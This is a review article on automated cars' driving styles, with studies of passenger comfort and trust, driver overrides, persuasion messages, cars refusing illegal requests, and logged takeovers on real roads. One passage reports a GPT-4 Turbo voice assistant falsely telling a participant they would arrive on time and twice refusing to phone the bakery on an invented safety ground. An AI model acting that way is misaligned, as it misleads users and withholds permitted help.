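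Participants rated the passive car the most comfortable, at 8.4 out of 10, followed by the rail car (7.9), a replay of their own steering (7.1) and the sportive car (5.8). Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own. Oncoming lorries made people less relaxed in every car except the passive one, although only 15% clearly noticed that the styles reacted to lorries differently. People can therefore be uneasy about a car's lane position without being able to say why.

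Rain lowered the sportive car's comfort rating from 6.3 to 5.3, although the car drove the same way as in dry weather. People may therefore find a fixed driving style too bold in the rain even if they accept it on a dry road.

Peng and colleagues also used a moving simulator, in which 24 participants rode along a road through countryside and villages. Two of the styles were recordings of other people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a machine-learning model trained on ten drivers. At 24 points on the road, participants rated either how comfortable or how natural the driving was. The researchers defined natural driving as close to the participant's own.

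The odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times as high for the defensive recording as for the aggressive one, and seven times as high as for the machine-learning model. The defensive car changed speed more smoothly than the model did, while the three styles differed little in lane position. The model's poor ratings may be due more to its rough speed control than to machine-like driving in general.

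Peng and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on sensation seeking, the tendency to seek intense experiences and take risks for them. The 11 higher scorers rated the aggressive car about as natural as the defensive one, but still found the defensive car much more comfortable. They apparently saw some similarity to their own driving in the aggressive style but did not want to be driven that way. In Basu's experiment, by contrast, people mostly preferred whatever they believed was their own style. The difference between high and low sensation seekers in Peng's study is uncertain, however, because the gap between the two groups' naturalness results is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

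### Trust in gentle and bold cars

In the experiment by Haselberger and colleagues, bolder driving reduced trust as well as comfort. Average trust was 3.95 out of 5 for the passive car, 3.55 for the participants' own steering and 3.04 for the sportive car. In the motorway experiment by Vasile and colleagues, however, trust in automated systems rose slightly after the ride, from 3.47 to 3.64, with no significant difference between people who drove like the car and people who drove more boldly.

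These results suggest that users lose trust in a car that is bolder than they are, while a car that is more cautious than they are makes them somewhat less comfortable but reduces their trust little. That would fit the distinction between distrust and dissatisfaction, and would mean that drivers who press the accelerator of a cautious car usually trust it well enough. But the two experiments used different cars, roads and questionnaires, and 42 people are too few to rule out a modest effect on trust.

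Trust also depends on who people think is driving. Psychologists at Ulm University put 24 students in the passenger seat of a motorway simulator, next to an experimenter who either pretended to steer or kept his hands off the wheel. Software drove the car in both cases. With a defensive style, average trust was 5.69 when students thought a human was driving and 4.75 when they thought it was the automation. With a sporty style, the figures were 4.18 and 4.05. On average, driving style affected trust about twice as much as the supposed driver did, and the supposed driver made little difference when the style was sporty.

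The psychologists also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates arousal. It was higher with the sporty style, but did not differ significantly between the supposed human and the automation. Skin conductance is an imperfect sign of distrust, since excitement or a warm car can also make people sweat. When the psychologists asked the students to describe an ideal driver, the most common answers concerned anticipation. A car that drives slowly could still disappoint such passengers if it brakes late because it failed to anticipate something.

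Oliveira and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style*, compared two ways for an automated pod to cross a junction. In the human-like version, the pod edged forward cautiously, as if to look, before crossing. In the machine-like version, it crossed assertively, as if it already had information that the road was clear. According to Peng and colleagues, trust did not differ between the versions. The human-like version was also the more cautious one, so opposing effects of human-likeness and caution could have cancelled out.

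One participant knew that nothing was coming but still wondered why the pod had not stopped, and said they would feel unsafe if it did this on a real road. Oliveira and colleagues recommend showing passengers the hazards reported to the vehicle by other vehicles or roadside equipment. This would help passengers who disagree with the vehicle because they lack its information, but not those who just want the pod to cross faster.

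### Why the results differ

Haselberger and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether people prefer their own driving style as inconclusive. This is partly because researchers have used words such as "defensive" for very different kinds of driving.

| Experiment | Setting | Gentle style | Bold style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Fixed simulator | Higher combined score for gaps, braking and turning | Lower combined score |
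| Peng and colleagues | Moving simulator | Recording of a calm driver | Recording of a faster driver |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Moving simulator | Up to 3.9 m/s² sideways | Up to 5.7 m/s² sideways |
| Vasile and colleagues | Motorway | Within speed limits; gaps of 1 to 2 s | None |
| Ulm psychologists | Fixed simulator | Starts overtaking 150 m behind | Starts overtaking 80 m behind |

The "sporty" car in Ulm began overtaking from 80 m back, a time gap of 2.2 s at 130 km/h. That is further back than the "defensive" car near Stuttgart normally followed, though a closing gap feels shorter than a steady one. The passive car that Haselberger's participants liked best could corner with a lateral acceleration of 3.9 m/s², while UNECE ordinarily caps lane-keeping systems at 3 m/s². Someone could therefore prefer the gentlest car in that experiment and still find a production car irritatingly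 slow in bends.

The results would be consistent if people wanted a car that drove a little more gently than they do but disliked one that drove much more gently. Basu's students could have been choosing the slightly gentler car, while the bolder Mercedes employees were riding in the much gentler one. Researchers could test this by giving each person a series of driving styles that depart from their own in small steps. Shah, Weber and Luedtke note in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that people can settle on stable preferences when they adjust a car's style themselves, but that it is unclear whether those preferences match their manual driving.

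The recordings of "own style" also differed. Haselberger's participants only steered while software controlled their speed, so the replay left out most of what makes a driver fast or slow. Haselberger and colleagues note that simulators without motion can lead people to drive faster than they would on a road. A student who disliked a recording from Basu's simulator may therefore have been rejecting an exaggerated version of their everyday driving.

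In moving simulators, motion sickness can skew the sample. The ten people who dropped out with motion sickness may have been those who most needed a gentle car. If so, the ratings from the remaining 32 would understate the preference for gentle driving.

The participant's role probably matters too. A driver knows before a passenger does that the car is about to turn or brake. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Most participants in these experiments were in a position like a passenger's, so the preference for gentle driving may apply better to passengers in driverless taxis than to drivers supervising an automated car.

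### What a rating leaves out

None of these participants had a reason to hurry. In Ulm, the sporty style saved 12 seconds over 8.6 km, but the students gained nothing by arriving earlier. Someone who gives a gentle driving style the highest rating in a laboratory might rate it lower when trying to reach a nursery before it closes.

Most participants also had no way to intervene, so their ratings cannot show how strongly they would have wanted to. A driver who finds a car slightly too slow might do nothing, because pressing the pedal is more trouble than waiting. Another might press the pedal often despite liking the car very much, because it takes almost no effort.

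Users may also override a car at particular moments even if they prefer its style over the whole drive. The 26 Mercedes employees who chose the automated car's style gave its lane choices an average comfort rating of only 0.21, barely above neutral. If they had had a wheel and pedals, some of them might have overtaken the vehicle in front and then happily let the car continue.

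## Experiments in which people can overrule the vehicle

Researchers can see when participants want the car to drive differently by giving them a pedal, a button or a voice command to overrule it. They can also check whether people who say they want a law-abiding car overrule it when it obeys the law.

### Pedal presses as a measurement

In *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a simulated, fully automated car drove through junctions in an aggressive, moderate or conservative style. Some junctions had a stop sign, and some had traffic crossing the car's path. Participants pressed the brake or the accelerator to show dissatisfaction with the driving.

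Averages of such data can mislead, because people often don't press at all. Suppose one person presses the accelerator halfway down at two junctions out of ten, and another presses it a tenth of the way down at all ten. Both average 10%, but one of them objected strongly to two junctions and the other objected mildly to everything. A two-part model avoids this by estimating separately whether people press and how hard they press when they do. In a common form, it is

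$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha^{\top}x_{ij} + a_i \qquad\qquad \ln y_{ij} = \beta^{\top}x_{ij} + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ presses at junction $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is the size of the press if there is one. The conditions $x_{ij}$ include the car's style and the type of junction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their effects. The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ allow for people who press more readily or more heavily than others in all conditions, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation.

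Participants pressed the accelerator more often and harder when the car was conservative, and the brake more often and harder when it was aggressive. The difference between the car's driving style and the participant's own affected how often they braked but had little effect on how hard. Perhaps a mismatch makes people quicker to decide that something is wrong, while the situation at the junction determines how hard they think they need to brake.

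The researchers describe pedal presses as an indicator of trust that is precise in time. This precision is an advantage over questionnaires, but people may press the accelerator because the car is too slow for them rather than because they distrust it. Brake presses are more likely to reflect distrust, since people often brake because they fear the car will not slow down enough.

### Matching the car to the driver

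If people intervene because the car's driving style differs from their own, matching the styles should reduce takeovers. Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, found that drivers trusted and accepted an automated car more when its style was like theirs. A conference version, *Investigating the Effects of Automated Driving Styles and Driver's Driving Styles*, describes 32 drivers, classified as aggressive or defensive using a questionnaire, who each experienced 12 scenarios in either an aggressive or a defensive car. How often they took over depended on the combination of the driver's style and the car's.

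Ma and Zhang's participants each experienced only one of two driving styles, so an aggressive driver could not show a preference for a slightly less aggressive car. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the rating experiments in which people preferred a car somewhat gentler than themselves. The sample was also small, with only eight people experiencing each combination if the researchers divided the drivers evenly.

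Ma and Zhang also report that acceptance mediated the effect of trust on takeovers. Drivers who trusted the car more found it more acceptable, and those who found it more acceptable took over less. However, answers to questions about trust and acceptance tend to rise and fall together, so statistical analysis can't easily establish which influences the other.

Two experiments used simulated Level 2 cars. One, *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), varied how the car adapted its driving style and found that trust was important to both preferences and takeovers. The scenario, the car's aggressiveness and the driver's use of the brake were also among the main factors correlated with preferences. A manufacturer might therefore be able to infer from braking that a driver wants a gentler style.

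In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023), 36 people experienced a car that adapted to their trust after each event, one that adapted to the style they said they preferred, and one with a fixed style. They liked the trust-based car best and took over from it least often. The car that followed their stated preferences may have done worse because people are poor judges of driving style, as Basu's students were when they tried to recognise their own.

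Participants who trusted the car more also wanted it to drive more aggressively and took over less, as Lee and See's theory predicts. But fewer takeovers are not necessarily better. Researchers who count all takeovers together would score a supervising driver's failure to make a necessary override as a success.

### Eleven ways to ask a driver not to speed

Researchers at Ulm University studied a conflict in which the car could not legally match the driver's style. In the persuasion experiment by Stampf and colleagues, 36 people wearing virtual-reality headsets had to collect their mother's birthday cake from a bakery that would close in two minutes. The car obeyed the speed limits of 50 km/h in a village and then 60 km/h on a straight road, and its display predicted they would arrive a minute late. Participants could raise the target speed in steps of 5 km/h or press a button to take over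 completely. The instructions warned them about hidden speed cameras, although the route had none.

Each person made the trip 12 times. On 11 of the trips, the car played a spoken message when they first tried to exceed the limit. Those using the speed buttons then had to press again to confirm. The messages included a command, a polite appeal, an apology, an explanation that they might be fined, and a joke that the weather would be good tomorrow if they kept to the limit. The harshest was a threat to report them. On the remaining trip, the car let them speed without a message.

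All 36 participants tried to go faster on every trip. They stayed within the limit on 5 of the 432 trips and exceeded it by more than 5 km/h on 393. Maximum speed did not differ significantly between the messages, or between any message and no message.

| Message | Trips more than 5 km/h over the limit (of 36) | Full takeovers (of 36) | Conflict (1–5) | Trust (1–7) | Acceptance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
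| None | 35 | 3 | 2.58 | 4.76 | 3.67 |
| Explanation about fines | 34 | 1 | 3.56 | 5.04 | 4.11 |
| Polite appeal | 30 | 3 | 3.76 | 5.00 | 3.89 |
| Very grateful request | 33 | 4 | 3.63 | 5.09 | 4.25 |
| Joke | 33 | 2 | 3.62 | 4.64 | 3.33 |
| Threat | 30 | 9 | 4.30 | 4.13 | 2.33 |

The threat and the appeal may have had a small effect, since six people on each of those trips stayed within 5 km/h of the limit, compared with one when there was no message. But the threat also produced the most takeovers. Using it could lead a few more drivers to obey the limit and several more to speed with the automation off.

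Most of the messages significantly increased perceived conflict, but apart from the threat they did little harm to trust or acceptance. Some participants said that a message had raised their trust. Participants could trust a car and still ignore its advice, so trust and overriding seem fairly independent here. Of the 36 participants, 34 said they had known the speed limit, so ignorance of the law was not the problem.

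Better explanations might still work. The explanation in this experiment was about fines, and none of the messages gave a reason for the limit on that particular road. One participant said they would have liked to know whether animals often crossed there or there had been many accidents.

### Staged lateness and imaginary fines

The bakery task gave participants a strong reason to speed. The trip took about three minutes at the legal speed, but they had only two, so they needed to average about 50% faster than the car's pace. Driving 5 km/h over the limit would not have been enough. Anyone who kept to the car's speed failed the task the researchers had set, and people in experiments usually try to do what researchers ask.

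Stampf and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Babel and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot used similar messages to persuade people to leave a kitchen. Almost all the messages worked better than saying nothing. Leaving a kitchen is presumably a smaller sacrifice than missing a birthday cake, so such messages may work only when people have little to lose by complying.

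Speeding in the experiment also could not hurt anyone or lead to a fine, so some participants would surely have driven more slowly in a real car. But people do speed on real roads. Stampf and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of German drivers admitted exceeding the limit on a rural road in the previous 30 days. The experiment is good evidence that drivers in a hurry will use a speed button to break the law, but its rate of 99% is probably far too high for ordinary trips.

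Repetition could also have affected the results, since participants might have learned over 12 trips that there were no cameras. However, the researchers found no significant change in maximum speed from earlier to later trips. A more serious limitation is that the participants averaged 26 years old, and many older drivers may be less willing to speed or more willing to follow a car's spoken advice.

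Despite these problems, the participants' choice of control shows that most of them wanted to change the car's speed rather than drive it themselves. They took over completely on only 39 of the 432 trips and otherwise used the speed buttons, which left the steering to the car. If a manufacturer removed the buttons but left the pedals, some of these small adjustments would probably become full takeovers.

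### Handing responsibility to the user

A manufacturer could also let users break a rule if they accept responsibility. Before testing this idea, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024, *Law and order*) showed 49 people online videos of automated cars obeying the law. In one video, the car drove past a friend waiting in a no-stopping zone and stopped at a car park 100 m further on. Only 16 people wanted the car to stop in the zone, but 35 said they would have stopped there themselves. Similarly, in the speeding video, 9 wanted the car to go faster, but 31 said they would have driven faster themselves.

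Many people apparently want the car to obey the law by default but also want to be able to break the law themselves. In each scenario, at least half said they would intervene, and about three-quarters said they would in the one with the friend by the road. People who say in a survey that automated cars should obey the law may therefore still override a car that does.

The researchers then put 30 people, aged 18 to 34, in a virtual-reality version of the parking scenario. They had to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. If they used the legal car park nearby, they waited about a minute for him to walk there. Each person did this ten times, under five arrangements, with and without other cars parked illegally along the street.

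In two of the arrangements, participants drove manually, and in one of these they heard a spoken warning about the zone. In the other three, the car drove itself and participants gave it spoken commands. When they asked it to stop in the zone, it did one of three things. It could offer them both control and responsibility, in which case a steering wheel slid out and they parked the car themselves. It could ask them to confirm the request and then stop there itself, which gave them only the responsibility. It could also refuse and drive to the car park.

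| Arrangement | Illegal stops (of 60 trips) | Conflict (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 52 | 1.80 | 3.44 |
| Manual driving with a warning | 47 | 3.24 | 3.49 |
| Control and responsibility shift to the user | 41 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Only responsibility shifts to the user | 46 | 3.32 | 3.79 |
| The car refuses | 0 | 3.29 | 3.87 |

Having to accept responsibility deterred few people. When the car asked them to confirm, they still stopped illegally on 46 of 60 trips, and on only three trips did they ask to stop and then change their minds. The stakes were low, since the German fine for stopping in such a zone was €20, or €35 for obstructing others, and nobody in the experiment had to pay it. Responsibility for a possible injury might have deterred more of them.

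Participants perceived no more conflict when the car refused than when it warned them and then let them have their way. A model in which perceived conflict was the same for manual driving with a warning and all three automated arrangements predicted the data about 29 times better than one in which it differed (a Bayes factor of about 29). This is surprising if conflict means that the user and the car are pursuing different outcomes, because only the refusing car prevented the outcome the user wanted. But even the refusing car picked the man up a minute later, so participants may have felt they got what they wanted in the end.

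The trust scores also favoured the refusing car, but most of its lead over manual driving came from one of the six items averaged in the scale. That item was about whether the vehicle performed well enough for the user to read or do something else, and manual driving naturally scored badly on it (1.38, against 3.50 for the refusing car). This difference accounts for about 0.35 of the refusing car's overall lead of 0.43 points. On the statement "I trust" the vehicle, the refusing car had the lowest average of the five arrangements, at 3.88, though the differences were not significant.

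Stampf and colleagues suggest that cars should refuse illegal requests, because refusal prevented every violation without measurably harming trust. This conclusion is reasonable for a short stop with a car park nearby, but less certain when refusal has worse consequences for the user. One participant said they felt somewhat powerless when the car did not stop, and another worried about when it might next ignore an instruction.

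### Arguing with a car that will not speed

*Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024) again asked participants to reach the bakery before it closed. This time the car had no steering wheel and would neither speed nor hand over control, so its refusal had greater consequences. Participants were much like riders in a driverless taxi.

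Participants could argue with a voice assistant that ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model. Eight had an adaptive assistant, which responded to what they said, while the other six had one that kept repeating its first answer. The researchers instructed the model to use a different approach on each of five trips: being dominant, distracting the passenger, being transparent, motivating them to accept the limit, and appealing to social norms. On another trip, the car refused without speaking.

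Silent refusal was the most frustrating, averaging 16.4 on a scale from 1 to 21. Transparency reduced average frustration to 10.0 and raised the acceptability of the car's behaviour from 1.79 to 3.29 out of 5. Adaptive dialogue was more satisfying than fixed warnings (−0.36 against −1.28 on a scale from −2 to 2), but both averages were negative. The researchers found no significant effect on perceived conflict, which is unsurprising because the car kept to the limit whatever it said.

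Good conversation may make a refusal easier to bear, but most participants still wanted to drive. Thirteen of the 14 said they would have preferred manual control after the silent trip, and 10 said so after the transparent one. With only 14 people, aged 21 to 34, the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

Several participants tried to trick or persuade the car into driving faster. One claimed that there was an emergency, and another told it that a sign showed a higher limit. Five bargained for a few km/h over the limit or argued that the road was empty. A manufacturer that let riders speed in an emergency or correct the car's map would therefore need some way to check their claims, because someone in a hurry has a reason to invent an emergency or misreport a sign.

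The assistant was also unreliable. It once falsely told a participant that they would arrive on time, and it twice said that it could not phone the bakery because calling while driving would be unsafe. The researchers had told the model to act as a human driver, and it followed this instruction too literally. Elsewhere, the adaptive assistant was useful because it offered solutions like phoning the bakery, which could get the participant the cake without speeding.

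### When a car blocks its user's input

A car with pedals and a steering wheel could also overrule the driver. Stampf and colleagues report that Dixon and colleagues studied cars that blocked takeovers or overrode the driver's input, and that Maurer and colleagues also studied cars that overrode input. People were more likely to accept these interventions when safety was at stake.

One probable reason is that in immediate danger, the intervention does not conflict with the driver's goal. A driver who steers towards a vehicle in their blind spot does not want to hit it, so a car that resists the wheel is helping them, and they can see a moment later that the intervention was justified. A driver who is late for the bakery wants to do what the block prevents, and nothing that happens afterwards will show them that they were wrong.

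The car and driver also have no time to discuss an imminent crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m every second, so it could hit something before a spoken warning finished. A block that prevents a crash is also brief, whereas a car that enforces the speed limit constrains its driver for the whole trip.

Danger is probably not the only thing that affects how people react to refusal, since nobody was in danger in either the parking or the dialogue experiment and people reacted quite differently. Refusal meant a minute's wait in one and defeated the whole purpose of the trip in the other. People may accept a block if it prevents obvious harm or barely inconveniences them.

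Drivers' acceptance of a block is a poor guide to when a car ought to impose one, though. Drivers notice a lorry in the next lane, but they may not feel the extra danger that their speed creates for a child on the pavement. So they might resent a block more when it protects other people than when it protects them. A car can also be wrong about the danger. If it detects a vehicle that isn't there and prevents the driver from steering round a real obstacle, the driver cannot correct the error. UNECE's limit on the force needed to override the steering protects against this in Level 2 cars.

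### Takeovers as a choice between gains

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, treat the decision to follow or reject a car's advice as a calculation. They asked 315 people in China to rate, from −10 to 10, how much they would gain or lose from each combination of advice and decision. One task was to decide whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction. Raters assumed that the advice was always right, so they could tell from it whether a vehicle was coming.

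| Driver's decision | Car advises avoiding | Car advises not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Real advice is sometimes wrong. If the car is right with probability $p$, the expected gain from a decision is

$$G = p\,g_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $g_{\text{right}}$ is the rating for that decision under the advice given, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ is the rating for the same decision under the opposite advice. The optimal perceived gain is the highest total that a driver could reach by choosing well, and the actual achieved gain is the total from the choices they made.

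Suppose the car indicates that there is no need to avoid anything, and this signal is right 90% of the time. Carrying on is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96, or about 2.1, while avoiding is worth only 0.8, so the driver should carry on. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, carrying on is worth 0.1 and avoiding is worth 2.4. The two options are worth the same at an accuracy of about 79%. Below that, an average rater should ignore the signal and avoid.

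The researchers tested the model on 54 people, who pressed keys to accept or reject advice from a simulated car with a stated accuracy of 60%, 90% or 99%. With unlimited time, participants scored an average of 15.4% below the optimum. In another experiment, also with 54 people, participants had very little time for each decision and tended to choose the safe option whatever the car advised. Being late for a bakery, by contrast, made people bolder.

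The model helps explain why the persuasive messages failed. A participant who needed the cake was certain to fail by obeying the speed limit and risked only an imaginary fine by speeding. Most of the messages changed neither outcome. A message about a real danger on the road could have lowered the perceived gain from speeding, and a phone call asking the bakery to stay open could have reduced the loss from obeying.

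But the model is less suited to preference overrides than to decisions about whether the car has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues calculated everyone's gains from the average ratings in their survey, so they assumed that all drivers weigh safety against time in the same way. A parent whose child is waiting at a nursery may value a saved minute much more than the average rater does. Under the model, the parent's override would be a poor decision, even if it was the best choice by the parent's own values.

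## Records of overrides on real roads

Drivers on real roads have their own reasons to hurry, and overriding the car to speed can hurt someone or lead to a fine. Researchers who log driving on real roads find that some drivers override the car because it seems too slow, and others because it seems to be getting too close to something. Which complaint is more common depends partly on what the researchers count as an override.

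### Commuters who gave their reasons

In the study of Porsche commuters, Schwager and colleagues lent 26 company employees a Cayenne or a 911 for a week each. They discarded nine people's data because of problems such as faulty loggers and poor voice notes, which left 17 drivers. The employees already knew the predictive cruise control and drove their usual route to work, mostly on rural roads. They had to use the function as much as possible but could override it whenever they wanted. After each override, they had to hand control back and dictate their reason.

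The 17 drivers made 165 trips covering 4,334 km and overrode the function 3,335 times, or about once every 1.7 minutes. The count includes changes to the set speed as well as pedal presses and cancellations. Some drivers overrode far more than others, so the researchers also calculated the shares for each driver and averaged them.

| Reason for the override | Average share per driver |
|---|---|
| Wanted a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
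| Wanted a different speed at a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Wanted to speed up or slow down at a different point for a new limit | About 10% |
| Wanted stronger acceleration or a different following distance | 3.4% |
| Met traffic the function was not built to handle | 27.7% |
| Function missed or misjudged another vehicle | 7.0% |
| Function had the wrong speed limit | 5.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

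Of all overrides, 53.7% were preference overrides and 40% were necessary overrides. The necessary ones happened because of the function's limits, such as having to brake for a red light (27.7% of all overrides), or because of wrong information (12.3%).

Many of the preference overrides were for speeding. On straight roads, 85.1% of the adjustments raised the set speed above the legal limit or used the accelerator to exceed it. These made up about 22% of all overrides. In most of the timing adjustments, drivers sped up before reaching a higher limit or slowed down later for a lower one. If all of these broke the limit too, speeding accounts for almost a third of all overrides. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some drivers who braked later may still have slowed to the new limit by the sign.

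The design of the cruise control inflates these numbers, because the driver has to readjust the set speed each time the limit changes. A car that let the driver save a preference for 5 km/h over the limit would record one override instead of dozens, even though the driver would speed just as much.

Only about 1% of overrides concerned following distance, and most of these were by drivers who pressed the accelerator to close up in queues at traffic lights. But Schwager and colleagues did not analyse changes to the gap setting. A driver who chose a short gap on the first morning would have had little reason to override it later, so the low figure is not evidence that drivers liked the default.

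When the function misjudged other vehicles, it showed too little caution roughly as often as too much. In just over half of these cases, it failed to detect a vehicle or lost track of one. In the rest, it reacted to a vehicle that was not in the way, such as a parked car.

The drivers also differed a lot. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and only three ever used the lever to set it below. Six drivers made more than 80% of the overrides that delayed braking for a lower limit. Some of this variation comes from the routes, because drivers whose commutes have few speed limit changes have few chances to override how the car handles them.

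### Overrides and satisfaction

Nine of the 17 drivers said they were satisfied with the function, and two said they were not. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied (correlation −0.60, p = 0.011).

The correlation was −0.53 for overrides inside the function's operational design domain and −0.32 for those outside it, which was not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for overrides in situations it was never meant to handle. That is plausible, but with only 17 drivers, the difference between the two correlations is too small to establish it. The true overall correlation is also uncertain and could easily be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.85.

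The correlation also does not show what causes what. Frequent overriding may annoy drivers, but drivers who already dislike the function may override it more, and a difficult route could cause both the overriding and the annoyance. The drivers worked for the company that made the car, which may have influenced their answers. Most owners, unlike these employees, can leave the function off on roads where it irritates them, so they probably override it less often than once every 1.7 minutes.

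### Cars that closed in too fast

Drivers look more cautious in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars carried equipment running openpilot, driver-assistance software that either drove the car or recorded what the factory system did. Volunteers contributed part of the data. Each clip shows the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off.

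In about 60% of these takeovers, the driver was about to turn, change lanes, or stop at a red light or stop sign. Treating every takeover as a sign of distrust would therefore mostly count ordinary manoeuvres. Wang and Zhou removed these and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver carried on in the lane or behind another car. The sorting was imperfect, since reviewers who relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels agreed with them only 79% of the time.

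Wang and Zhou then asked whether drivers take over when the car approaches the vehicle ahead differently from how a person would. They measured looming, which is the closing speed $c$ divided by the gap $s$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{c}{s}$$

Looming is the inverse of time to collision, the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed. To get a human standard, the researchers fitted a car-following model to the way drivers braked after 822 takeovers. The fitted acceleration is

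$$a = -3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\Lambda$$

where $v$ is the driver's own speed in m/s, and the response comes after a delay of about a third of a second. The model starts from the car's actual position and speed one second earlier and predicts how much looming there would be now if a human had been driving. Excess looming is the amount by which the real figure exceeds this prediction.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 m behind a lorry, and closing at 2 m/s. The model's driver would brake at about 0.8 m/s². Allowing for the car's response time, it would be closing at about 1.5 m/s a second later, with looming of about 0.038 per second. Without braking, the car would still be closing at 2 m/s, with looming of 0.053 per second, so the excess would be about 0.014 per second.

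The main analysis covered 1,887 episodes in which a car under automation began closing on another vehicle. Drivers took over within three seconds in 308 of them. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming. In the lorry example, the odds would be about 30% higher than with no excess looming.

By this standard, the cars that drivers took over from tended to drive too boldly, but driving too boldly is not always dangerous. The car behind the lorry would not have hit it for another 19 seconds, and the automation might have braked gently in plenty of time. The driver could reasonably call the takeover necessary, though an engineer might call it a preference for earlier braking.

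The human standard may also be too strict. It comes from drivers who had just taken over, some because something had worried them, and they may have braked harder than on an ordinary trip. Excess looming also adds little to the predictions of simpler measures. Including it raised the model's score for identifying takeovers from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why the danger often grows after a takeover

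In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. This alone does not show that the drivers made things worse by taking over.

But many of them presumably took over because the gap was already shrinking. When two cars hold their speeds, the time to collision falls by one second every second, whoever is driving. A car that has been closing steadily therefore reaches its lowest value so far at the moment of takeover, and goes lower an instant later. Wang and Zhou give the condition for it to rise again:

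$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{TTC}$ is the time to collision and $b$ is how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead. At a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision keeps falling until $b$ exceeds 1 m/s². Drivers need a moment to brake that hard. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A driver rescuing the situation would also produce this pattern.

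Whether a takeover helped depends on what the automation would have done next. The driver may have prevented a crash if the automation had not detected the other car, but may have lost time by interrupting it if it was about to brake hard. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the recordings cannot show this, but some cases are suggestive. Among 749 takeovers that the researchers reviewed because the driving looked risky, 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. Some of these drivers probably saw a danger that the automation had missed.

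### Autopilot and Super Cruise

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have for years recorded drivers using Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) report in *Takeover Context Matters* that drivers begin far more handovers in real traffic than the systems do. They grouped 739 takeovers by what the car did in the following ten seconds. In 63% its speed and direction changed little, in 23% it braked, and in 7% it accelerated strongly from a low speed.

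The takeovers in which drivers accelerated hard look like overrides of caution. With Super Cruise, they happened at an average of 24 mph, after the car had slowed by an average of 11.5 mph behind another vehicle. Yang and colleagues infer that drivers objected to the braking. However, there were only 12 such takeovers with Super Cruise, all 16 drivers in the study were men, and nobody asked them why they took over. Many of the takeovers by braking happened because the driver was about to leave the highway.

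In these recordings, made between 2016 and 2018, the car's lowest speed in the ten seconds before an ordinary Autopilot takeover averaged almost 6 mph above the limit. Tesla drivers often didn't need to press the accelerator to speed because Autopilot was already driving above the limit. A car may therefore have few accelerator overrides on record because it lets its driver set and keep an illegal speed.

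Few overrides can also mean that the driver has stopped supervising. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, reports that the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32% immediately after they engaged Autopilot. They also looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more often. Drivers who are not watching the road will rarely object to the car's pace, but they will also fail to notice when the car needs correcting.

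LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, collected data from 5,829 privately owned vehicles over 2.8 million miles driven with Super Cruise. In free-flowing traffic, the cars' median speed with Super Cruise on was only 0.2 mph lower than when their owners drove the same stretches of road manually or with cruise control alone. Yet at the usual level of free-flowing traffic, braking harder than 2.6 m/s² was 37% less common with Super Cruise on.

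Drivers also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often with Super Cruise on, and when they did, they asked the car to do it more often than they steered themselves. By contrast, the 19 Tesla drivers in *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) made more of their lane changes manually than automatically, even though they used Autopilot heavily. Drivers may be willing to delegate a manoeuvre if they like how the car performs it, but neither study measured that directly.

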